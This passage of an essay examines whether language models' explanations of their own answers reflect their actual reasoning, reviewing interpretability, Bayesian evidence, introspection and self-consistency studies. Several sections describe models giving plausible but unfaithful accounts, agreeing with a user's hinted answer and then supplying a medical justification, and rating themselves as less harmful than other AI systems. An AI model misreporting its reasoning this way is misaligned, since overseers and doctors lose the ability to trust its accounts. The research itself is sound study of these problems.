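*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows why affecting the answer isn't enough to make part of a model count as its reasoning. Yavuz gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capital cities with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But the selected neurons' values were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with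 their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The answer depended on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about Paris or any other particular answer.

Activities are what the parts do to one another. For example, a pattern for high blood pressure might strengthen a pattern for high risk in a later layer, and researchers could test this by changing the first and checking whether the second changes. "The model weighs up the risk factors" is a placeholder for an activity until someone can say which numbers the network combines and how.

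Organisation includes the order of these events. The answer "high" might be fixed before the network generates any reasoning, or only afterwards. Part of the organisation is also in the software that samples each token, which is outside the network.

### Matching the model layer by layer

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain neural networks by finding the causal mechanisms inside them. Ayonrinde, who is at the UK AI Security Institute, and Jaburi argue that it has a definite target. They call this target the model's "ur-explanation", the ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of the internal structures it learned in training. They then define a kind of faithfulness for the internal-steps reading:

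*An explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a model M over some set of inputs D to the extent that the activations s_i that E gives for each layer i closely match the model's own activations x_i.*

They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which only requires the explanation to produce the same outputs as the model. A formula that adds points for age, smoking and blood pressure might reproduce every rating the heart-disease model gives. The formula would be behaviourally faithful, but it wouldn't be explanatorily faithful if the model recalls textbook cases instead of adding points.

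The sentence "because his blood pressure is high" doesn't specify activations for any layer, so the definition can't be applied to it directly. Someone would first have to turn the sentence into a procedure and say which step corresponds to which part of the network. Two people could do this differently and reach different verdicts.

An explanation can also match the activations without being useful. A complete record of every calculation in a run matches perfectly, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it even proves that the network gives that output for that input. But it is too long to be useful, as are the complete descriptions that Craver doesn't require. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that a network can only be interpreted at a given scale of precision, and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. Faithfulness is therefore well defined once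 people have chosen the inputs, the level of precision and how to measure it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim also requires the ur-explanation to be unique. They defend this with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. Networks are very successful on data they weren't trained on, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that they contain real structure. They apply the same argument to researchers' explanations. If an explanation predicts the activations in each layer and its parts pass Harding's conditions, they argue, it would be a miracle if it were nowhere near the ur-explanation.

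The argument gives good reason to think there is some structure to find. It gives weaker support for the claim that only one description of that structure is correct, because two different descriptions could predict the same activations. Hodgkin and Huxley made a similar point about their equations.

The definition also leaves out the written steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a model, which turns a text into probabilities for the next token, from a system, which also samples tokens and may use tools or several models. Mechanistic interpretability, in their sense, explains the model, but doctors use the system. Even an account that was explanatorily faithful for every token might not show a doctor how a long chain of thought led to the rating.

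### Explanations that only track behaviour

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people can often judge whether a decision was justified without knowing the computation behind it. For example, if people know that a council banned tall buildings because it wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary, they can argue about whether that was a good reason without examining the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks automated systems that do the same jobs as people should normally face the same standard.

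Zerilli borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, without following its code. An explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often good enough if it is short and predicts the system's decisions well. Zerilli doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs and desires.

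One of his examples is a network that rates prisoners who are up for parole. Its goal is to assign risk scores, and its beliefs include whatever generalisations it learned in training. Suppose it rates prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, or if they have many previous offences or have behaved badly. Anyone who knows this can predict a low rating for a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scored 7. This is an explanation on the disposition reading, and it can be true whatever steps the network goes through.

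Zerilli also considers a model that doesn't receive a prisoner's race but uses criminal history and age, which are correlated with race in most datasets. An explanation that cited race would be partly misleading, but he thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the model's scores accurately. On the four readings, this explanation is false about the input features but could be true about the model's disposition. A prisoner who suspects discrimination might reasonably care more about the disposition.

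The best reply to Zerilli is that a language model may have something like an ulterior motive. A parole officer with a secret connection to a prisoner might not act on his stated beliefs, so those beliefs wouldn't explain his decision. Zerilli says that machine-learning systems have no ulterior motives, but he was writing about networks trained to reproduce labelled examples. A language model trained on human approval may have learned to agree with users. It could choose a rating because the doctor seemed to expect it, then give a medical reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a purely behavioural explanation can't cover every possible input, so it is unreliable for unfamiliar cases.

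Zerilli concedes that people need deeper explanations when simple ones don't predict well, when engineers want to prevent malfunctions, and sometimes when a system relies on a correlation nobody understands. His argument works best for a doctor who wants to know whether a rating was reasonable, and is much less useful to an overseer who needs to know what the model will do in untested conditions.

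### Whether a network has a mechanism at all

In *Axe the X in XAI* ("XAI" is short for "explainable AI"), Páez doubts that standard accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks. He is replying to Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, who argued in 2021 that four such accounts apply to networks no matter how complex they are. One is Machamer, Darden and Craver's account of mechanisms. Páez objects that this account requires parts with physical properties and causal activities, whereas the "signals" in a network are numbers. The computer's circuits do contain real causes, but he sees no way to match events in the circuits to the network's mathematical operations.

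He also argues that a scientific explanation has to be true, and that nobody can establish that an explanation of a network is true. Many different settings of a network's weights can produce equally accurate predictions, so he thinks nobody can verify which one produced a given answer.

This argument about weights isn't convincing for anyone who has the model. A developer can read the weights from a file and doesn't have to infer them from the training data, which may not determine them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers can know every weight exactly and intervene at any point in the network. Páez's argument is stronger for outsiders who use a private model. He is also right that knowing the weights is very different from knowing what they do, which makes a true explanation difficult but still possible to find.

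Páez would prefer to drop the word "explanation" and ask whether people understand a system well enough to use it. They can show this by correctly predicting what would happen under different conditions, or by fixing the system when it goes wrong. A simplified model of the network can help them do this even if it isn't strictly true. This is a sensible standard for many users. But a simplified model of the heart-disease system that added up risk factors could pass most of these tests and still leave out the textbook. Whether it is close enough to the truth therefore depends on what people want to do with it.

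In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman agrees that networks aren't causal but keeps much more of the usual account. He argues that a machine-learning system is an abstract object, like a mathematical function, which different computers can run. A physical computer has causes and effects, but the function doesn't, just as nothing causes 2 + 2 to be 4.

Outputs still depend on inputs. If the blood pressure had been 120, the function would have given a different rating. Buijsman finds that a change to an input or an internal value can meet all of James Woodward's conditions for an intervention once the word "cause" is removed from them. Researchers can therefore keep their experiments and describe the results as mathematical dependence.

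Buijsman needs the input to explain the output and not the other way round, but a mathematical relation can often be read in both directions. Some programs start from a desired output and calculate the smallest change to the input that would produce it. He answers that software has a built-in order, because a value in an early step can't depend on one in a later step.

A defender of causal explanation can reply that this order comes from running the program, which is a physical process. The doctor also wants to know why this particular patient received this rating today, and a hardware fault could be part of the reason. Buijsman acknowledges that the abstract system and the physical one give the same answers only if nothing malfunctions. The disagreement affects what to call the dependence but makes little difference to how researchers should test for it.

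### When there may be no single answer

Sampling is one reason to doubt that there is a single fact about why a model answered as it did. The same model can rate the same patient as high-risk in one run and low-risk in the next, and its explanations can vary too. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the varying predictions undermine a common assumption behind tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

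Much of the problem goes away if we separate why the model gives an answer a certain probability from why a particular run produced that answer. Suppose the heart-disease model answers without a chain of thought and gives "high" a probability of 70%. The network's computation determines that figure, and the patient's blood pressure may explain why it is 70% and not 20%. But three runs in ten would produce "low", so this run produced "high" by chance, and nothing about the patient explains that. Researchers who change the blood pressure should therefore compare probabilities over many runs, since a single changed answer might be luck.

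When a model writes a chain of thought, chance can also affect the steps it takes to its answer. If one run happens to begin with the patient's smoking and another with his age, they may continue differently and end in different ratings. What the model wrote in each run is still a fact, but only about that run.

The other reason for doubt is that networks spread their computation over many parts. Yavuz also tested three small language models on questions that take two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. He copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone into a run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as "France", above the right one.

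Yavuz next tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the model's preference. This happened more often when the model was less confident at the start, though he chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. In such cases it would be wrong to call either subset *the* reason for the answer, but it is still a fact about the network that more than one set of neurons can change the answer.

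Explanations that contradict each other are harder to deal with. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on small networks in which many different circuits, or parts of the network, perfectly reproduced the network's behaviour. Each circuit also had several valid interpretations, so even strict causal tests did not identify a unique algorithm or location. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a similar case in which two research teams proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, and both seemed valid.

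They suggest choosing between rivals by qualities such as simplicity. One of their measures is

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where P(data | E) is the probability of the observations if explanation E is true, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. They call an explanation "hard to vary" if no small edit would raise this score. The measure penalises explanations that people have patched to fit awkward results. But two very different explanations can both be hard to vary, so it may not leave a single winner.

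Some limit on what counts as an explanation is necessary. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a result that, under minimal conditions, every network implements every algorithm if the translation between the network's internal states and the algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily complicated. In the same way, a long enough codebook can turn any book into *Hamlet*, but the text of the play then comes from the codebook. The paper also notes that the reasons for excluding such translations have to come from something beyond an account of what happens when people intervene.

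Sensible limits rule out many explanations but may still leave several. Two teams might disagree about which neurons the heart-disease model uses to recall the textbook case and still agree that the rating came from recall. The hospital could then act on that agreement. If one team found that the model recalled the case and the other found that it calculated the rating from the patient's figures, the hospital wouldn't know whether to worry about an outdated textbook. The teams would then need a test for which the two explanations predict different results.

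## When plausibility counts as evidence

Suppose the hospital has narrowed the question to two hypotheses. Either the heart-disease model worked out its rating from the patient's figures, or it recalled a textbook case. When the doctor asks why it rated the patient as high-risk, the model answers that his blood pressure is high, and the doctor finds this convincing. How far this should move the doctor towards the first hypothesis depends on a short argument:

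1. A model's explanation supports a hypothesis about its reasoning only if the model is more likely to give that explanation when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.
2. A model trained to sound convincing would often give the same explanation either way.
3. So a plausible explanation is weak evidence of the reasoning, unless the explanation depends on the process it describes.

Premise 1 applies to evidence of any kind. A wet pavement is usually evidence of rain. But if a shopkeeper hoses the pavement down every morning, a wet pavement is very little evidence of rain, because it would be wet anyway.

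Premise 2 is a claim about what training does to models. The algebra experiment by Ferreira and colleagues supports it, because their model rarely admitted using the forbidden solutions, and did so at about the same rate whether or not the solutions helped.

### The argument in numbers

Let H be the hypothesis that the model used the patient's figures, and let E be the event that it gives the blood-pressure explanation. The likelihood ratio is

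P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on H after seeing E are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

Here are some invented numbers. The doctor starts with a belief of 0.5 in H. The model gives the explanation with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.8 if H is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1.125. The doctor's belief rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

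An engineer then rewrites the record so that it no longer resembles the textbook case, but leaves the figures alone. The rating would stay the same with probability 0.9 if the model used the figures, but only 0.3 if it recalled the case. The rating does stay the same, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the doctor's belief that the model used the figures from 0.53 to 0.77. This fairly modest test raises that belief much more than the explanation did.

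The doctor couldn't get the same benefit by asking the model to explain itself ten times. Multiplying ten factors of 1.125 would raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.76, but this is valid only if the answers are independent once we know whether H is true. A model that tends to give textbook reasons will probably give them every time, so the later answers add almost no evidence.

Good models may usually reason sensibly, in which case their sensible explanations are usually true. That is a reason for the doctor to start with a belief higher than 0.5 before reading the explanation. The doctor shouldn't count it again afterwards.

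An implausible explanation can be better evidence than a plausible one. Suppose the epilepsy model's explanation is that it relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit. A model trained on approval would rarely write this. If the model gives this explanation 10% of the time when it is true and 1% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a 0.5 probability that the explanation is true rises to 0.91. Such explanations would stop being good evidence if developers rewarded models for giving them, because the models might then give them when they were false.

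### Genuine rivals and severe tests

So far, "H is false" has meant only that the model recalled the textbook. In practice, H could be false in several ways, and the probability of the explanation if H is false is an average over them. As Forber argued about biology, finding the genuine rival hypotheses comes before testing them.

Suppose the doctor's note to the model hinted at a high rating, and the model may have simply agreed. The doctor assigns probability 0.5 to the model having used the figures, 0.3 to the textbook and 0.2 to the hint. The model would give the blood-pressure explanation with probability 0.9 if it used the textbook and 0.65 if it followed the hint, so the weighted average is still 0.8. Rewriting the record leaves the hint in place, so a model that followed the hint would keep its rating with probability 0.9. The same result therefore raises the doctor's belief in the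 figures to only 0.67, instead of 0.77, and also raises belief in the hint, from 0.15 after the explanation to 0.19.

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim earns support only by passing a test it would probably have failed if it were false. With the textbook as the only rival, a false explanation passes the rewriting test 30% of the time, so the test is moderately severe. If false explanations passed only 5% of the time and true ones still passed 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 18 and the doctor's belief would rise from 0.53 to 0.95.

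Mayo asks how often a method of testing would mislead people, instead of assigning probabilities to hypotheses. This suits cases like the doctor's, where nobody has a good reason to choose a starting probability of 0.5. Researchers can estimate how often false explanations pass a test by trying the test on models whose reasoning they already know.

David Watson applied Mayo's standard to explanations of machine-learning systems in *Conceptual Challenges for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) and complained that most methods ignore error rates and severe testing. For example, a tool that highlights the most important words in a text will highlight some words whatever the model did, so its users need to know how often it highlights the wrong ones. Asking people whether a self-explanation sounds right is a particularly weak test, because a false explanation from a model trained on approval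 would probably pass.

### Lovely explanations

Peter Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991) distinguishes two senses of "best" explanation. The likeliest explanation is the one most probably true, and the loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power gives an explanation that is very likely but not at all lovely. A conspiracy theory can be lovely because it ties many odd facts together, and still be very unlikely.

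Lipton thought that scientists judge which explanation is most likely partly by how lovely it is, and that this often works. But it only works if true explanations tend to be lovelier than competing false ones. Training a model on approval weakens that connection for its explanations of itself. Loveliness may therefore be a poor guide for a doctor reading a model's self-explanation, even if it is still a decent one for a scientist choosing among hypotheses.

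### The exception

Premise 3 makes an exception for explanations that depend on the process they describe. How much this helps depends on how often it happens. Suppose that in a share d of cases the explanation comes from the process, so the model gives the blood-pressure explanation if it is true and doesn't if it is false. In all other cases the model writes whatever sounds best, which is the blood-pressure explanation with probability c. The likelihood ratio is then

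[d + (1 − d)c] / [(1 − d)c]

With c set to 8/9 and a starting belief of 0.5, the results are:

| Share of explanations that come from the process | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.125 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 2.125 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 11.125 | 0.92 |

The doctor's original numbers correspond to a share of one in ten. If the share were nine in ten, the explanation alone would be better evidence than the rewriting test.

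Researchers test for this kind of dependence by looking for privileged access, a model's ability to report facts about itself more accurately than an outside observer could infer them from its behaviour. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because if an outsider can give an equally accurate account, the model may also have inferred its own account from its behaviour.

### What people can report about themselves

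Psychologists faced the same problem with people's explanations. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

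Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgements with a theory about what a sensible cause would be, without observing the actual cause. Their best evidence came from comparing people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. In one study, students read a job applicant's file and said how details such as a spilled cup of coffee had affected their opinion of her. Outsiders who had heard only the question guessed much the same effects. The students were mostly wrong, and the outsiders were also accurate on the one judgement the students got right.

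Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they work on a problem, but go wrong when someone later asks about things they never attended to. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) questioned the stockings study. If shoppers moved from left to right and switched whenever the next pair seemed no worse, position affected their choice only through that rule. The shoppers' explanation, "It was the quality", would then be closer to the immediate reason than Nisbett and Wilson allowed.

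Later experiments have found that people can sometimes describe accurately how they made a choice. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the importance people said they gave to different features of a choice correlated at about 0.80 with the importance they actually gave them. The human evidence therefore gives no general reason to trust or dismiss self-explanations, but it does show why an outsider's guess is the right comparison.

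### Models that predict their own answers

Some apparent self-knowledge in models can be inferred by an outsider with the same information. A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks tokens. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a follow-up in which other models judged the temperature from the same prompt and sentence, and the model that wrote the sentence did no better than they did. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, so its report followed the style of the text, which anyone could read.

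In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found a more convincing case. They asked models about answers the models hadn't yet written. For example, a question might give the words "Near the summits of Mount" and ask for the second character of whatever the model would write next. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 70B on thousands of facts about its own answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so the advantage didn't come from one model being more capable. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap.

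Binder and colleagues then changed how GPT-4o answered by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. They gave it no new examples of predicting itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests that the predictions depended on something in the model that had changed along with its answers.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could do this by self-simulation, working out its answer internally and then reading off the second character. But as Plunkett and colleagues point out, self-simulation only gives the model information about what it would answer. The heart-disease model might recall the textbook case and so predict that it would rate a patient "high", yet have no information that it had recalled anything.

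The advantage also disappeared on a question closer to real explanations. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether hints or follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, trained on the same facts, was right 76.5%.

Another group of experiments tested whether models can sort sentences using labels derived from the models' own activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that simple classifiers that saw only the input could predict these labels as well as the models did. When the labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than if they had always chosen the more common label.

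In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made the comparison without training the models first. They measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, and asked each model to predict its own rates. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted each model's behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

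This looks much like Nisbett and Wilson's result. The models seem to have a theory of how AI systems behave and apply it to themselves with a favourable bias. On harmful behaviours, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The frontier models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at picking out which tendencies were their own. Part of the failure could be because forecasting is difficult, since the models saw only the opening situation in the evaluations with long tasks. The comparison was fairer in the simpler evaluations, where they saw everything.

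*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, however, reports that models' own explanations help predict their answers more than other models' explanations do.

### Preferences that the researchers already know

Predicting an answer is different from explaining it. To test explanations directly, researchers need a model whose reasons they already know. Plunkett and colleagues made such models by training preferences into GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

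The researchers invented 100 choices for fictional or famous characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each choice involved five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute got a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 decisions per character that followed these weights, but never showed them the weights. They asked the models to make new decisions and to report how heavily they weighed each attribute in separate conversations, so the models couldn't look back at their decisions when reporting. The models also couldn't use common sense to guess the weights, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

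GPT-4o's reported weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights that guided its decisions, and GPT-4o-mini's at 0.50. Reports from the original models, without the fine-tuning, correlated with those same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. When Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. Reports also improved for new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't trained into the models.

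These results rule out the possibility that the model was guessing from what people usually want, but they don't show that its reports came from the process that made its decisions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning may have separately trained the model to decide in a certain way and to describe itself as deciding that way. The reports would then be accurate because of the training, but they might stay the same if the decision process later changed.

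Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated this experiment on five open Qwen3 models of different sizes, whose internals they could examine. All five learned to make decisions that fit the new preferences, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report those preferences accurately, and only late in training. Partway through one training run, its decisions correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its decisions. Later in the run, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up giving reports that tended to be the opposite of what they did, and nobody has explained why.

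Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether a model's decisions and reports relied on the same parts of the network. They added small sets of trainable weights to the earlier and later versions of the 32-billion-parameter model and trained each set on one new character. This gave them 32 pairs of models that all made good decisions, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the added weights contributed to its decisions and to its reports. The average similarity between these two patterns of contributions was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means the patterns are the same.

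To check this, the researchers switched on only the added weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer of these weights to recover the same share of the effect.

This is the most direct evidence that the exception in premise 3 sometimes holds, since it connects the reports to the mechanism behind the decisions. But all the accurate reporters were built on the later version of the model, so other effects of longer training could explain part of the difference. Another experiment reduces that concern. A 14-billion-parameter model gave much more accurate reports when the researchers trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers, which suggests that where a network stores a preference affects whether it can report that preference.

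The two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so a low score can't show that a particular model's reports are ungrounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model that makes up an account that happens to be right. The doctor would find it very hard to tell such a model from one that reported its actual reasons.

### Concepts injected into the activations

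Researchers can change a model's activations directly, instead of training a preference into it, and test whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked about a word such as "dust", subtracted its average activations for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

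Lindsey set four conditions for what the study calls introspective awareness:

- **Accuracy:** the model's description of its internal state is true.
- **Grounding:** the description would change if the state were different.
- **Internality:** the model hasn't worked the state out by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model has registered something about the state before it puts it into words, and isn't just blurting out a word that the injection made more likely.

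Lindsey tested the last condition only indirectly, by requiring the model to say that it noticed something before it named the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The same injections didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

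In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply. In the next turn, Claude normally said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. So Claude's account of its intention depended on its earlier activations. The account was still false, because Lindsey had written the word. An explanation can therefore depend on a model's internal state and still be wrong about what caused the output.

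*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the detection result in open models, injecting 821 concepts into large Qwen and Llama models. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses, and neither model reported one in the few dozen trials without an injection. But neither model correctly named the concept in more than 14% of responses at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

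Lederman and Mahowald take this to mean that the models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is, and then make up the content. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection and naming in a Gemma model to largely separate mechanisms, which supports the split between the two. It also reports that, before the later stages of training, the model claimed to detect injections about equally often whether or not there were any.

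The detection result depends on the details of the experiment. In some conditions, injections also led Qwen to say it felt as though it had hands, but less often than it reported an injected thought. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a document about introspection reduced a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while similar information improved a Qwen model's accuracy.

Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's experiment doesn't distinguish the hypothesis that a model can detect changes to its activations from the hypothesis that it can only detect unusual states. In every trial with an injection, someone had altered the activations and the model's state was unusual, while in every trial without one, neither was true. A model with either ability would therefore do equally well, so the likelihood ratio between the hypotheses is about 1, however many trials the researchers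 run.

Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported injections in these trials too. When asked to choose between a changed prompt, changed activations and no change, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. Larger models or models trained for the purpose might do better. But for now, success at the original task can't show that a model monitors its activations in particular.

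Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked a model which one it was. A general sense that something is wrong isn't enough to answer correctly. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, chose the right sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple classifier trained on the activations at the point where the model answers was right 99.1% of the time, and a classifier found the sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network. The injection therefore leaves an obvious trace, and a model that can report it may be unable to report anything subtler, such as whether it worked out a rating or recalled it.

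### Training models to explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked models about ordinary computations in the network, which is closer to what a doctor needs. They ran experiments on a model to find the right answers and then trained models to predict them. Some questions were about activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another to see which ones affect the output. For example, if the model is completing "Paris is the capital of" and researchers copy in some activations from "Rome is the capital of", will its answer change to Italy? They also asked whether and how a model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without the hint at the end.

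Li and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size to answer these questions about the original Qwen3-8B. These are the percentages of fully correct answers:

| Question about Qwen3-8B | Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of replacing activations | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Effect of removing the hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

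The scores from before training matter most to people who ask an ordinary chatbot why it gave an answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B's explanations of how a hint affected its answer were rarely correct. After training, they were much more accurate than those of another model trained on the same examples.

The advantage may have an ordinary explanation. For the patching questions, and for questions about what a pattern of activations represents, Li and colleagues fed the activations directly into the explaining model. A model is naturally better at reading activations in its own format. On the questions about patterns, explainers did better when their activations were more similar to the target's, and an older Llama model explained a newer one about as well as the newer one explained itself. The hint questions didn't supply activations, but a copy of Qwen could perhaps answer them by working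 out what it would say with and without the hint. Strictly speaking, the trained copy was explaining the original model rather than itself, since training had changed the copy.

Even so, an explanation obtained by self-simulation would depend on the right process, as premise 3 requires. It is less clear whether the advantage extends beyond hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a test on more natural conversations, in which Qwen3-8B and a Llama model learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Both improved a lot with training, but neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model, trained on the same data, could predict it. The improvement therefore gave no evidence of privileged access.

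*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. The share of explanations that come from the process that produced the answer may therefore be high for one kind of question and close to zero for another. To estimate that share, a hospital would have to test the heart-disease model's explanations of its ratings on cases where it already knew what the rating depended on. It couldn't take the figure from experiments on condos or injected words.

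## Tests of whether a model's account agrees with its behaviour

A hospital that uses a model over the internet can't see the model's activations, but it can give the model more inputs. If the heart-disease model's explanation attributes a patient's high-risk rating to his blood pressure, the doctor can change the blood pressure in the record and get a new rating. Researchers call this a self-consistency test, which checks whether a model's explanation agrees with its other outputs.

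### Deleting the decisive words

If a model says that certain words decided its answer, it shouldn't be able to give the same answer without them. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, turned this idea into a test that needs nothing but a chat window. For a film review, it works like this:

1. Ask the model whether the review is positive, negative, neutral or unknown.
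2. Ask it to list the most important words, such that nobody could determine the sentiment without them.
3. Replace those words in the review with "REDACTED".
4. In a new conversation, ask the first question about the redacted review.

In one test, a model classifies a review as positive or negative and lists the words that mattered most, which are then redacted. The explanation passes if the model can no longer tell which the review is. In a variant, the model does the redacting itself. It could pass by redacting everything, which would explain nothing, but Madsen and colleagues didn't see models do this.

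The results varied between models and tasks. The largest Llama 2 model listed the right words for simple questions about where a person was, but not for film reviews. Mistral, a much smaller model, did far better than the others on film reviews. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested newer models on three other tasks. The words these models picked largely matched human judgement but didn't fully reflect the models' own decisions. Randl and colleagues describe such explanations as the model's "guess", based on its training data.

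A model can also fail the deletion test after naming the right word. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, measured the influence of each word w in a short social media post x as

I(w | x) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

where ŷ is the model's answer. This is how much less probable the answer becomes when the researchers redact the word. Redacting the most influential word changed the answer in only 34.2% of posts for one model and 30.4% for a larger one. Since there were only two possible answers, hardly any other single word could have done better. A model that always named its most influential word would therefore fail a one-word deletion test about two times in three.

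### Inserting a word

In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed two tests that have been widely copied. One adds words to the input. If the answer changes but the new explanation doesn't mention the added words, that explanation fails.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates this with a model that judges whether one statement follows from another. The model says that "3! = 2×3" follows from "3! = 1×2×3" because 1×2×3 means 2×3. When the researchers change "3! = 2×3" to "3! = one times 2×3", the model says that the new statement neither follows from the other nor conflicts with it, and gives the reason that 2×3 = 3!. Adding "one times" changed the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention those words.

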